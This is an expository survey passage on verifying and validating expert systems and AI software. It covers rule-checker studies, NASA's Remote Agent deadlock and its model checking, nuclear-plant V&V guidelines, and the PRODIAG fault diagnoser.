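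They then drew the graph for the backpack rules that take over when side A fails, which had 12 paths. Four were real, one for each combination of A and B working or failing in backup mode, and these matched the groups they had already derived from the inputs. The other eight could never happen. Two appeared because the program used two flags to record the same fact, whether side A had failed. The other six appeared because the graph left out constraints, such as the rule that only one side can be under suspicion at a time.

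A false path is therefore a useful sign of untidy code, and the agreement between the two methods gives some assurance that the testers did not overlook a case. But the graph shows only which rules can trigger which, not which of two triggered rules will fire first, so it would not have revealed the backpack's dependence on rule order.

### A hundred lines of BASIC

Rushby and Crow suspected that the backpack program was an ordinary procedure written as rules. To find out, they rewrote it in BASIC, a simple conventional programming language. Their version took about 100 lines, compared with 1,467 for the corresponding 97 CLIPS rules, and also checked for missing and multiple commands. It was only a proof of concept, and they had not verified its response to every command. It therefore shows that the program could be much shorter and clearer, but not that it would have been more reliable.

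They concluded that the original program, which its builders had presented as an expert system, was "not AI software in any meaningful sense". It compared thruster settings with a table and followed a fixed series of steps, without searching for a solution or using rules of thumb. The programmers had needed so many rules because they could not write one general procedure in CLIPS and reuse it for each command. Four of the rules had the wrong attitude-hold setting, probably because the programmers had copied nearly identical rules by hand.

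This weakens the backpack as a test of methods for checking expertise, since it contained little expertise. It is better evidence about rule languages. Rushby and Crow called it a dangerous delusion that a programmer could change the rules without worrying about the order of execution, as advocates of these languages claimed. They thought that no known technique could assure the reliability of a CLIPS program big enough to do the backpack's real job. They advised NASA to re-examine any rule-based program intended for critical use and ask whether it needed rules.

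### What rule checkers made of the same rules

EVA and COVER, two of the tools that look for anomalies in rule bases, were natural choices for checking the backpack rules. In *Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems*, Lockheed's developers describe running EVA on them. Rushby and Crow doubted the value of one of EVA's methods for such a program. The method drew a graph that connected two rules whenever a conclusion of one matched a condition of the other, without checking whether the first rule also blocked the second. Nearly all the backpack rules used the same few facts, so the graph had a great many connections and showed almost nothing about how the program ran.

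COVER's developers at Concordia University ran their tool on the backpack and three other working systems. Preece gives the results, from which the totals are:

| Rule base | Purpose | Size (rules and similar items) | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | Diagnosing and handling faults | 170 | 10 |
| TAPES | Recommending adhesive tapes | 230 | 25 |
| DISPLAN | Planning health care | 405 | 66 |
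| DMS1 | Diagnosing and repairing faults for Bell Canada | 1,060 | 17 |

Of DISPLAN's 66 anomalies, 40 were conflicts, 17 deficiencies, 5 redundancies and 4 circular rules. The largest rule base had far fewer anomalies than DISPLAN, so the size of a rule base was evidently a poor guide to how many it contained.

COVER found 10 anomalies in the backpack rules and Rushby and Crow found 11 problems, but the similar totals do not mean that the lists match. COVER treated the rules as logical statements, so it could not have detected that rearranging them would make the program fail. An anomaly may also be harmless, so the 10 anomalies are not necessarily 10 faults. Preece reports that COVER detected genuine and potentially serious faults in all four systems. This is good evidence that such a tool is worth running, but nobody knew how many faults the systems contained, so the share that COVER missed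 is unknown.

### Static checks against testing

Seeded faults solve that problem because the researchers have a complete list of them. Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai, in *Comparative evaluation of expert system testing methods*, used this approach at the University of Minnesota on an expert system that diagnosed problems in chip manufacturing. It had 41 rules. They seeded faults into the specification and the design as well as the finished program, then compared three ways of finding them. A static checker looked for conflicts and redundancy. In structure-based testing, the tester chooses cases that exercise each part of the program, and in function-based testing, cases that cover what the program is supposed to do. Preece summarises the percentage of faults that each method found:

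| Method | Faults in the specification | Faults in the design | Faults in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static checker | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Structure-based testing | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Function-based testing | 75% | 92% | 62% |

The static checker found the fewest faults at every stage. It did best on faults in the specification, perhaps because these leave more traces in the rules. Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang note in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that one early mistake can cause many faults in the final program.

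Preece gives two reasons not to generalise from these figures. The program was small enough to test exhaustively, which favoured testing but is rarely possible with industrial systems. The static checker could only compare rules in pairs and could not follow chains of them. He also points out that the study did not record which faults more than one method had found. An engineer choosing two methods needs to know this, because the second is useful only if it finds faults that the first misses.

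### People with and without tools

The value of a static checker depends on what people do with its reports, because it does not repair faults itself. Miller, Hayes and Mirsky tested this at the company SAIC, as part of a project to write guidelines for expert systems in nuclear plants. *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* describes the three-day experiment. The 20 participants came from three nuclear utilities, the US nuclear regulator's training centre and several other organisations. Ten examined an expert system that tracked emergency procedures in a boiling water reactor, and the other ten examined one that assessed the safety of a pressurised water reactor. Both were real systems with seeded faults.

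All participants learned four methods of inspecting the rules or tracing them back to the requirements. Half the participants on each system worked only by hand, and the other half also received results from two tools. One tool, VERITE, was an improved version of COVER. The other, MetaCheck, did not exist, so the researchers simulated the reports it might produce with additional engineering information about the plant.

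Preece reports that groups with VERITE found 59% of the seeded faults and groups with MetaCheck found 69%. Groups with a tool found almost twice as many faults as those working by hand, in 18% less time, and raised half as many false alarms. This implies that the people working by hand found about a third of the faults, although many of them knew the nuclear field well.

The result for VERITE is more useful because a builder could actually run VERITE. The 69% for MetaCheck shows what people might do with a better tool, if someone could build it and supply the plant information it needed. The groups were small, with only five people working by hand on each system. The experiment also did not include running the expert systems on test cases, so it does not show whether static checks or testing should come first.

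### Three tools on a satellite's batteries

In *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet tried to compare verification tools at the University of Savoie. Their expert system, GIBUS, used 207 rules to advise operators on the batteries of a satellite in low orbit. The batteries power the satellite for 35 to 40 minutes at a time while it is in the Earth's shadow. If they discharge too far, some cells can reverse polarity and produce hydrogen, which may destroy the satellite.

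The researchers started with a stable version of GIBUS and made three faulty copies. Different people, all experienced in debugging such systems, independently seeded 25 or 26 plausible faults into each copy, without regard to what the tools could detect. The researchers then applied three tools separately. SACCO checked for inconsistent and redundant rules. A simple completeness checker checked for attributes and rules with missing connections, such as a value that a rule needed but no rule supplied. SYCOJET generated test cases, which the researchers ran on all the versions to compare the results.

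The tools together found 16 of 26 faults in the first copy, 22 of 26 in the second and 17 of 25 in the third. That is at least 61% in each copy and 71% overall. The totals by type of fault are more informative:

| Type of fault | Seeded | Found by any tool | SACCO | Completeness checker | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or class | 13 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong value for an attribute | 14 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
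| Wrong attribute | 12 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Missing rule | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong, missing or extra condition | 13 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Typing or editing slip | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Faulty conclusion | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **77** | **55** | **30** | **26** | **25** |

The tools missed nine of the ten wrong numbers. In a rule base that sets drug doses or battery limits, a wrong number could be the most dangerous fault. A rule with a threshold of 50 degrees instead of 40 is still consistent with the other rules and leaves no gap. A test can expose the error only if its value falls between the two numbers, and SYCOJET generated test values at random instead of near the limits in the rules. A team using these three tools would need another way to check the numbers.

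The three tools found similar numbers of faults, and a difference of five out of 77 is too small to rank them. Each found some faults that the other two missed (8 for SACCO, 13 for the completeness checker and 10 for testing). Only the completeness checker found missing rules, and testing found more faulty conditions than either of the others.

Published accounts disagree on how much the tools overlapped. Preece says in his 2001 review that less than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool, but the tables in the original study give 24 of the 55, or 44%. The recommendation to use all three still holds, since dropping any of them would have lost at least 8 faults, but the tools were not especially complementary. Together they found 55 faults, close to the 56 or so expected if each had found its share independently of the others.

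The methods differed much more in the time they took than in their results. For each faulty copy, SACCO needed about 16 minutes of computing and two hours of a person's time. The completeness checker ran in a second, but its reports took four hours to analyse because the cause of a gap was often far from where the gap appeared. Testing took two days of human analysis. Generating the test cases had also taken nearly two days of computing on an old machine, and the researchers expected newer ones to be 10 to 100 times faster.

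Even the largest test set, with 38 cases, was designed to fire only 46% of the rules. Larger sets usually found more faults, but in the first copy the set of 38 found fewer than the set of 29. Preece and colleagues could not explain this.

The amount of testing probably explains much of the disagreement between the GIBUS and Minnesota results. SACCO found 39% of the faults in GIBUS, close to the static checker's best result at Minnesota. Testing found only 32% in GIBUS, but 54 to 92% at Minnesota, where the system was small enough to test exhaustively. Adding a completeness checker to SACCO raised the share of GIBUS faults found by static analysis to 58% (45 of 77).

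### Do seeded faults resemble real ones?

The researchers in the Savoie study had a working copy of GIBUS, which a real project would not have. They used it to supply the right answers for the test cases and to dismiss false alarms, since any anomaly that appeared in both the working and the faulty copies was evidently harmless. The figures therefore measure how many faults the tools can reveal to someone who already has the right answers, and exclude the time a real team would spend on false alarms.

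Unusually, the experts on GIBUS were not available, so the researchers could not use the SACCO checks that relied on experts' declarations or ask experts for realistic test cases. With such help, the tools might have found more faults.

A larger doubt is whether seeded faults resemble the ones that occur naturally. The backpack is a useful comparison because nobody seeded its faults. Some of them would fit well among the eight types on the Savoie list. "Thruster" for "thrusters" is a typing slip, and the four rules with the wrong attitude-hold setting have a wrong value for an attribute. But the dependence on rule order fits none of the eight types. The rules involved were written as intended, but their authors misunderstood CLIPS.

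The backpack's failure to handle two commands is a kind of missing rule, but it differs from the missing rules in GIBUS. The Savoie researchers deleted rules from a finished program, which could leave other rules needing a value that nothing supplied. The completeness checker tested for this. When programmers never think of a situation, they write nothing that refers to it, so there may be no such gap for a checker to find. Seeding faults into a finished program probably produces too many slips and too few misconceptions, and the static tools are much better at finding slips.

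Preece considered the Savoie study the best evidence so far for combining several methods, but he thought three faulty copies of one system were too few for statistical confidence. The results of the five studies cannot simply be pooled, because the studies used different expert systems, different tools under the name of static checking, and slightly different types of seeded fault. An average of Minnesota's 19% and SAIC's 59% would therefore not describe any tool an engineer could use.

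Preece found no data on how many faults formal proof could find, and every study had applied its methods to the finished rules instead of an earlier model of the expert's knowledge. He proposed a much larger experiment in which researchers would build reference versions of several kinds of expert system, collect information on the faults made in real projects, insert those faults automatically and run every method on enough copies to get reliable statistics. He admitted this would be difficult, partly because developers do not like to advertise their failures. Until then, he thought the available studies supported only the modest conclusions that the methods seemed to complement one another and that none was so weak that engineers should stop using it.

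### What developers did in practice

While researchers were comparing tools, most developers relied on simpler methods. NASA and IBM surveyed them for *Expert system verification and validation survey, delivery 4* (1990). Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert summarise the answers in *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*. Seventy people, nearly all developers, responded and described about 60 projects. Most of the systems were for diagnosis, mainly in aerospace, and 70% were in operation.

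Fifty-two percent of the systems had no documented requirements. Developers mostly checked a system by comparing its results with what they expected and by asking the expert. The expert checked the rules in 59% of cases, although the SAIC experiment suggests that people reading rules without a tool miss most of the faults. Two-thirds of respondents reported using function-based testing, and 44% reported using structure-based testing.

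Follow-up interviews made that last figure less encouraging. Many developers had tried to write test cases for all the important rules but had not measured how many rules the cases fired. They generally tested each rule as if it were independent of the others and did not try to cover interactions between rules. Such testing would probably miss faults like the backpack's, which came from how correct rules worked together.

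The developers' opinions of their systems were also hard to reconcile. Of those who gave a view, 96% thought their expert system was at least as reliable as ordinary software. Yet 75% of respondents estimated that the system was less accurate than expected, and more than 60% that it was less accurate than the human expert. These are all estimates, not measurements. The low accuracy ratings may also reflect expectations that were too high, since most respondents had expected the program to be at least as accurate as the expert.

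The survey prompted NASA and IBM to teach developers existing methods. *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation* (French, Culbert and Hamilton) describes a four-day workshop that covered more than 50 techniques. A few weeks later, the organisers contacted some of the students, who most often said they had not yet had a chance to use any of the techniques.

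The organisers then worked directly with two NASA groups. One was building BLSS, a program that helped flight controllers diagnose electrical failures on the shuttle. Its developers had considered one kind of testing finished when the program passed about ten special cases. French and colleagues helped them write requirements, including the minimum competency requirements that Rushby had proposed, and planned tests to estimate how often the program failed. When this help ended after six to eight months, the developers had drafted the requirements and design but had not begun formal testing. They did not seem to be following the plan as closely as French and colleagues had hoped.

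The other group was assessing prototypes for the control centre of the planned space station. NASA changed much of the station's design before the prototypes were ready, and none of them got as far as being tested for correctness.

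## Did formal verification protect an autonomous spacecraft?

In May 1999 NASA's Remote Agent, a program that planned its own work, became the first AI software to control an operational spacecraft when it ran the probe Deep Space 1 in two trials. Two years earlier, computer scientists at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked part of its code with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model of a system can reach, and found five errors. About 20 hours into the first trial, the Remote Agent stopped carrying out its plan because of an error just like one of those five, in code that nobody had checked this way.

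### Three programs in charge of a probe

Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands, but they could give the Remote Agent goals instead. The trial used only two: take an hour each day to work out the probe's position, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the three programs that turned such goals into commands. The planner chose and scheduled tasks, such as turning to point the camera at asteroids and photographing them to find the probe's position. The Executive broke each task into commands and ran several tasks at once. Livingstone, the diagnosis program, compared the sensor readings with what the commands should have produced, and suggested a repair if something had failed. If the repair did not work, the Executive put the spacecraft into a safe idle state and requested a new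 plan from the planner.

All three programs worked from models of the spacecraft, which Rushby had recommended over rules of thumb. Comparing statements in a model can expose contradictions but not timing errors. The Executive's tasks ran concurrently, meaning the computer switched between them at moments the programmers did not control. Even if each task was correct by itself, the program could fail if a switch came at the wrong moment, much as the backpack's rules failed when they fired in the wrong order.

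### A model checker and a missing lock

Suppose two tasks exchange messages. Task A looks for a message and replies if there is one. If there isn't, A goes to sleep until a signal wakes it. Task B sends a message, signals A and waits for the reply. The signal has no effect if A is awake. The result depends on the order of events:

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| B sends, A looks | A finds the message and replies |
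| A looks, A goes to sleep, B sends | The signal wakes A, which replies |
| A looks, B sends, A goes to sleep | Both tasks wait forever |

In the last row, A has found no message and is about to sleep when B sends one. The signal comes too early, so A goes to sleep anyway. A is now waiting for a signal from B, and B is waiting for a reply from A, so the two are deadlocked.

A model checker finds the deadlock by working through the possible states. A state here is what A and B are each about to do. Either task could move first, so the checker follows both possibilities, then does the same from each new state until there are no new ones. This example has eight reachable states. In one of them neither task has finished and neither can move, and the checker reports the steps that lead there. The remedy is to put A's look and sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code protected by a lock,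 so that B can't interrupt between them. With the lock in place, the checker finds six states and no deadlock.

A tester would see this deadlock only if the computer happened to switch tasks in that brief gap. A model checker does not depend on that timing, but the number of states it has to check grows very fast. Ten tasks with five positions each can have nearly 10 million combinations. Engineers therefore have to simplify the model, often several times, and a simplification can remove details that matter, as Menzies and Pecheur (2004) explain in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*.

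### What SPIN found in 1997

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues applied the SPIN model checker to the core of the Executive in April and May 1997. This code kept tasks from working against each other. A task that needed the camera on, for example, first had to lock that condition in a table so that no other task could turn the camera off. A background task, the daemon, compared the table with the state of the spacecraft. If a locked condition no longer held, the daemon had to interrupt every task that relied on it.

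SPIN could not read LISP, the language of the Executive, so the team rewrote about 3,000 lines of it by hand as a 500-line model with only a few tasks and conditions. This took 12 person-weeks, and the checking took about one more. SPIN itself typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, in at most 20 seconds.

The team checked two requirements. Every task had to release its locks before it ended, and every task that relied on a failed condition had to be stopped. One of the five errors broke the first requirement, because the daemon could interrupt a task just as it was releasing a lock, and the lock then stayed in place. The programmers had protected all the other code against such an interruption. Three errors broke the second requirement, and the fifth only caused some code to run twice.

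One of those three was the error in the example above. The daemon checked the table, confirmed that nothing had changed, and went to sleep. If a condition failed between the last two steps, the daemon went to sleep anyway. Havelund and colleagues recommended putting those two steps in a critical section.

The Executive's programmers said that they would probably not have found these errors otherwise, and that the verification had also identified a major design flaw. That is a good result for 13 weeks of work, but it did not prove the rest of the core correct. Havelund and colleagues had simplified the code by judgement, without proving that the model kept every error in the original, and they accept that they may have left some out. They also did not model the planner, Livingstone or the rest of the Executive.

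### Checking the diagnosis models

Livingstone's models needed much less preparation. Its model of a valve, for example, has four modes: open, closed, stuck open and stuck closed. Each mode is defined by what must be true in it (no flow through a closed valve) and what changes it (a command to open). This is already a list of states and the steps between them, which is what a model checker needs. In *From Livingstone to SMV*, Pecheur and Simmons wrote a program that automatically translated such models for the SMV model checker.

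They checked that the spacecraft's components could reach every mode, and that exactly one change of mode applied at each step. If two apply, the model requires a valve to be in two modes at once. If none applies, the model does not define what happens next. Rule checkers looked for the same kinds of faults, called conflicts and deficiencies, in rule bases. SMV found several minor bugs in the Deep Space 1 models, which engineers had already tested extensively.

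A later Livingstone model, of a plant for making rocket propellant on Mars, had about 10⁵⁰ states, and SMV could check it in less than a minute. SMV represents a whole set of states with a logical condition, such as "the valve is closed", instead of listing them one by one. The model was also shallow, since every state was within three steps of the start. The number of states alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model checker can handle a model.

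Pecheur and Simmons checked only the models. They trusted Livingstone, the program that reasoned from the models, as a programmer trusts a compiler, because it was stable and hardly changed between applications. But even a flawless model doesn't guarantee that Livingstone will identify a fault correctly.

### Testing the planner

The planner had too many possible inputs and plans for anyone to examine them all, so its developers relied on testing. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes two ways the planner could fail, by producing an incorrect plan or by producing no plan in the time allowed. A second program checked each plan against requirements that spacecraft engineers had reviewed in English, so no expert had to grade the plans.

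The testers described the planner's input with 20 parameters and picked between 2 and 10 values for each. This allowed about 30 billion combinations, though some could never occur, so they chose 126 cases that together covered every possible pair of values. In another 119 cases they changed one value at a time in a problem the planner was known to solve, which made failures easier to explain. Each round of just under 300 tests, including some of the planner's interfaces, took about six work-weeks. Running the tests took half a day, and people spent most of the rest updating the tests and working out why the planner had failed.

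The two sets of cases found 88% of the known bugs that led to incorrect or missing plans, but only half of the known bugs in the interfaces and the planner's search program. The true shares were probably lower, because these figures leave out bugs that nobody found. One bug depended on three values: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation session and the length of a turn. Tests that cover only pairs of values can easily miss such a bug, and the developers found it by chance.

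In March 1999, two months before the flight, new restrictions from the mission's managers forced the team to compress a six-day trial into two days. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the tighter schedule made planning harder, and the planner sometimes ran out of time. This was most dangerous after a fault, when the Executive would need a new plan. A fault could occur in any of the trial's 172,800 seconds. The team identified 25 moments when the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at or around them. They found two more bugs and calculated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of start times, about 14 minutes in total. They prepared a procedure for that case and went ahead.

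By this stage a repair could be riskier than the bug, because every change required new tests. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. It often chose to plan the trial so that a known bug would not matter. This policy is reasonable for known bugs but offers no protection against unknown ones.

### The deadlock in flight

The first run began on 17 May 1999, and confirmation reached the ground at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. The Remote Agent planned its work, handled a simulated camera fault and started the ion engine. At about seven the next morning, the controllers realised that it had not turned the engine off when it should have. The Executive was stuck, but the spacecraft and the rest of the Remote Agent were healthy. The controllers collected information about the problem and then ended the run, with about 70% of the trial's objectives achieved.

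By late afternoon the developers had found the cause. One of the Executive's tasks had checked for a new event, found none, and was about to wait for one when an event arrived. The task missed it and went to sleep. The task that produced those events was waiting for a signal from the first, so neither could continue. The code had no critical section around the check and the wait.

The deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level tests, and Nayak and colleagues say that the two tasks had passed this point safely thousands of times on the ground. But even 3,000 safe passes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 1,000, and only if the timing was the same in space as on the ground. Havelund and colleagues point out that the timing of concurrent tasks is highly sensitive to the computer's operating environment.

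The developers quickly wrote a repair, but the mission's managers declined to send it because it had not had enough testing. The team considered the deadlock very unlikely to recur in a shorter run. On Friday the unrepaired Remote Agent ran a new six-hour trial and met all the remaining objectives. During this run, a message about the ion engine went missing and left the Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state, but the error turned out to be harmless. The team had known about this weakness and had decided that fixing it was beyond the scope of the trial.

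The formal check had removed several dangerous errors, but it did not protect Deep Space 1 from this one. The probe was protected by a safety net: controllers or the ordinary flight software could disable the Remote Agent with a single command. This works for any error, including those nobody has foreseen. But it requires a spacecraft that can wait safely while people find out what is wrong, which Deep Space 1 could do while cruising between planets but a landing probe could not.

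### The same error twice

On the day of the second run, the Remote Agent team gave the Ames group the Executive's code without saying where the error was, and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group knew only that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an Executive process. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, which they passed to colleagues on Saturday without saying what they suspected. The colleagues wrote a simplified version in Java, and the group's new tool, Java PathFinder, translated it for SPIN. They found the deadlock by Sunday morning.

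This is better evidence that model checking can confirm a suspected error than that it can find an unknown one. Members of both teams had noticed that the code resembled the 1997 error, which narrowed the search considerably before SPIN proved their suspicion right.

The team also simplified the event counter. In the original program it had no upper limit, which would have given SPIN an unlimited number of states to check, so they made it return to 0 after 2. They did not prove that this was safe. After three new events, for example, the counter would be back at its earlier value, as if nothing had happened. They later used an automatic tool that avoids this problem. Because the program only compares counters, the tool replaces them with true-or-false conditions, such as whether two counters are equal. If a step leaves a condition uncertain, the checker tries both possibilities. An engineer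 still has to choose suitable conditions, or the result will be too rough to be useful.

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the 1997 work missed the error. Its purpose was to try out the method, not to approve the Remote Agent for flight, and the faulty code was written after that work ended. A wider check in 1997 would have made no difference. The new code needed its own check, or at least a search for the known pattern of a test followed by an unprotected wait. That would have taken far less effort than the original study. Once the group had a suspicious fragment, they simplified it in about two hours, compared with 12 person-weeks in 1997.

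The Remote Agent's developers had concentrated their formal testing on the models of the spacecraft. They expected a general-purpose reasoning program to be sound if it had worked for years with many different models, but newer code did not have that record. Bernard and colleagues concluded that the reasoning programs need formal verification too, and that several missions could share the cost because the programs stay the same from one mission to the next. The Executive was not yet that stable in 1997, since its developers were still adding to it after the SPIN verification had finished.

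## How did plant operators and regulators treat expert systems?

NASA's managers could fly the Remote Agent with known bugs because Deep Space 1 could wait safely for help. Nuclear reactor operators had less room for error, and they also had to satisfy an outside regulator. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute jointly paid for guidelines on checking expert systems, which the company SAIC wrote in eight volumes in 1995. The two nuclear expert systems that SAIC worked with gave advice, and people made the decisions. Some chemical companies went further and let expert systems adjust valves.

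### How much checking a system needs

SAIC had little existing practice to build on. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Verification and validation of expert systems for nuclear power plant applications*, an earlier methodology, noted that few expert systems were in operational use, particularly in critical fields such as nuclear power. A later survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that verification and validation were far less common for expert systems than for ordinary software. Developers who did check an expert system almost always waited until it was complete.

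SAIC therefore started from ordinary software engineering. According to *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, the team assessed which of 52 types of defect each of 153 conventional techniques could detect. The techniques worked well on every part of an expert system except the rule base. The inference engine, the screens and the connections to plant sensors are ordinary software, so engineers can test them in ordinary ways. For the rule base, SAIC added methods for examining the rules without running them, including one for checking what they mean.

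No project could apply all of these techniques. To choose among them, an engineer answers three questions, which the fifth volume of *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* sets out:

1. How far has development got: requirements, design or implementation?
2. Which part needs testing: the rule base, the inference engine, some conventional software or the whole system?
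3. How strict does the checking need to be?

For the last question, the engineer puts the system in one of three classes, based on its complexity and the integrity its job requires. Class 1 is the strictest. The answers determine which of the 16 packages in the *Guidelines* applies. Each package lists the methods to use and their order, the assurance each method gives, the qualifications the testers need, and the results that justify accepting, conditionally accepting or rejecting the system.

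Treating the inference engine as a separate part makes sense because many expert systems can use the same engine, so its users can share the work of checking it. But some faults arise from how the parts interact. The rules for the astronaut's backpack worked only if the engine fired them in an order that its documentation did not guarantee. A tester who checked the rules and the engine separately could have passed both.

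Class 1 systems needed the strictest checks, but SAIC admitted to having less information and less confidence about them than about the other two classes, at least for the realistic tests at the end of the process. The team had based its advice on 39 validations of nuclear software, almost all of them in Class 2.

### Six kinds of realistic test

These final tests, called validation scenarios, run the complete system through situations it should be able to handle, usually difficult ones. They come after the tests that look for programming errors or feed the system unreasonable inputs. Mirsky, Hayes and Miller, who wrote the sixth volume of *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, sorted the scenarios by what the tester compares the system with:

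| Type | What the tester compares the system with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Measurements from a working nuclear plant | Mostly cover normal operation, and instruments drift |
| Test | Measurements from an experimental facility | The facility is nearly always smaller than a real plant |
| Basics | A textbook calculation from physical laws | Usually too simple for the real situation |
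| Code | Results from an accepted program for the same task | The other program may be wrong |
| Licensing | Results for accidents that regulations or official guidelines specify | The accidents are deliberately pessimistic, so nobody has measurements of them |
| Regression | Results from a trusted set of earlier cases of any type | Cannot validate a major new function |

The first five types are listed in order of preference for new software, based mostly on how closely each represents a real plant. A tester starts with plant scenarios and moves down the list only when they run out, leave part of the system's job uncovered or do not suit it. The tester must include any licensing scenarios that apply, regardless of this order. For a modified program, the tester first runs some regression scenarios to check whether the change has broken anything that used to work.

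In practice, the industry used licensing scenarios most often, although they were at the bottom of the list. They accounted for 33% of the uses that SAIC recorded, compared with 27% for plant scenarios and 20% for test facilities. Companies evidently ran the cases that the regulator asked about. In those cases they could compare their program only with other programs that the NRC had accepted, and two programs can agree without matching a real plant.

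The preference for plant data also has an unavoidable limit. Plants spend nearly all their time in normal operation, so they supply few measurements of the emergencies in which an adviser matters most. Testers must use less realistic types of data for those emergencies.

SAIC found no standard or rule of thumb for how many scenarios are enough. The surveyed projects used between 2 and about 3,860 scenarios, and most used between 10 and 70. SAIC also didn't set a numerical standard for passing. A tester accepts the system if its results are in "reasonably close agreement" with the data, and accepts it conditionally if the tester has to explain a significant difference.

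The survey was also weaker evidence than SAIC's experiment with seeded faults, which counted how many faults people found. Mirsky and colleagues presumed that a set of scenarios was adequate if the NRC had accepted the software, so their survey shows what satisfied the regulator but not how many faults such scenarios find.

### Two advisers for reactor emergencies

Mirsky and colleagues tried their procedure on the same two expert systems SAIC had used in the experiment. System A helps the operators of a boiling water reactor choose and follow the right emergency procedure. The guidelines called for 12 to 20 scenarios, with an emphasis on plant data.

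The team chose six plant scenarios from the NRC's reports of unusual events and other published sources. They included a loss of outside electrical power at Vermont Yankee, an event at Browns Ferry in which the reactor only partly responded to an emergency shutdown, an excessive rate of cooling at LaSalle, and oscillations in the water supply at Dresden. None of the test-facility, textbook or program comparisons suited System A, so the team had to take the remaining scenarios from the bottom of the list, the accidents in the licensing documents.

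No regulation covered programs that track emergency procedures, but the NRC had guidance on the procedures themselves and on the events they should cover. A written procedure is a convenient gold standard because testers only have to check that the program points to the step the procedure requires, and experts do not have to agree on the best action in each case. If the procedure is wrong for some emergency, a program that follows it will pass the test and still give bad advice.

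Twenty scenarios are too few to measure reliability. If they were a random sample of emergencies and System A passed them all, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 14% of emergencies. SAIC offered the scenarios as a demonstration to follow more thorough testing, and still wanted an experienced nuclear engineer to make the final selection.

The Kuosheng nuclear plant in Taiwan installed a version of System A adapted to its own reactors. The NRC used System B at its emergency operations centre to inform the reactor safety team of the state of a plant's critical safety functions. Neither system shut down a reactor or started a pump, so their use does not show that the NRC would have let an expert system take such actions.

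### Diagnosing faults in a cooling system

Argonne National Laboratory's PRODIAG had a narrower job than System A, and its developers published figures for how well it performed. Reifman, Vitela and Wei (1995), in *Combined Expert System/Neural Network for Process Fault Diagnosis*, tested it on the chemical and volume control system in a simulator of the Braidwood nuclear plant. This system uses pumps, valves, tanks and heat exchangers to regulate the amount and chemistry of the reactor's cooling water. PRODIAG's rules came from physical laws, for example that water entering a pipe must come out again, and it used a database of the piping to identify which component could have caused an imbalance.

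Reifman and colleagues put one fault at a time into the simulator and tested PRODIAG in three stages:

| Stage | Faults | What the developers knew |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 20 | Which fault each was, and they used these faults to check the logic of the rules |
| Semi-blind | 38 | Which fault each was, but they had not used these to check the rules |
| Blind | 39 | Only which types of fault were possible |

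Over all 97 faults, PRODIAG produced these results:

| Diagnosis | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| The right fault alone | 48% |
| One of two possibilities | 13% |
| One of many possibilities | 28% |
| Wrong | 3% |
| None | 8% |

PRODIAG was seldom wrong, but it gave a single diagnosis less than half the time. A list of possible faults is still useful to an operator who can inspect, say, three suspect valves. It would be a poor basis for automatic repair, because the program would have to choose one fault to act on.

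The combined figures probably overstate PRODIAG's performance a little. The developers knew the identity of 58 of the 97 faults and had used 20 of them to check the rules. A utility deciding whether to buy such a program would learn more from the 39 blind cases alone.

All of PRODIAG's wrong diagnoses came from faulty instruments, as did a quarter of the cases in which it gave no diagnosis. It had only a few rules for recognising a bad reading, a task Reifman and colleagues considered outside the project. Half of the undiagnosed faults were too mild for PRODIAG to detect. In the remaining quarter, the simulator had produced data that broke the physical laws in PRODIAG's rules, so the program detected an inconsistency and stopped, which exposed errors in the simulator.

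The tests were simpler than real plant operation because only one component failed at a time and the readings contained no noise. Stanley (1992), in *Expert Systems in the Process Industries*, reports that noise was a persistent problem for industrial users. A fluctuating reading can briefly cross a limit and set off a chain of false conclusions. Some users had their systems raise an alarm only after a condition had lasted for some time, which reduces false alarms but delays real ones. PRODIAG's results do not show how it would have handled this trade-off.

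PRODIAG also had a part that learned from data. Its developers plotted the readings of two flow meters against each other, so that normal operation appeared as a single point. Faults in different sections of pipe moved the point along different curves. The developers fitted the curves to simulated faults, rotated them slightly to make regions, and trained seven small neural networks to recognise those regions. The networks located every fault in the validation tests, but most of the tests used the same types of fault as the simulations, so the results are little evidence of how the networks would perform on other types.

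Researchers still test diagnostic programs by putting faults into a simulator. *OperAItor* (2026) describes AI agents that operate a simulated chemical process. A statistical monitor learns how the measurements normally vary together and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. It confirmed a biased pressure sensor within a minute, whereas PRODIAG had made its worst mistakes on instrument faults. A diagnostic program based on rules of thumb ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios and among its top three in all 20. The two other methods tested, one of which used the language model GPT-5 mini, also had a true fault in their top three every time. Like PRODIAG, the rule-based program was better at producing a short list than a single answer, but the two programs were tested on different plants, so their figures cannot be compared directly.

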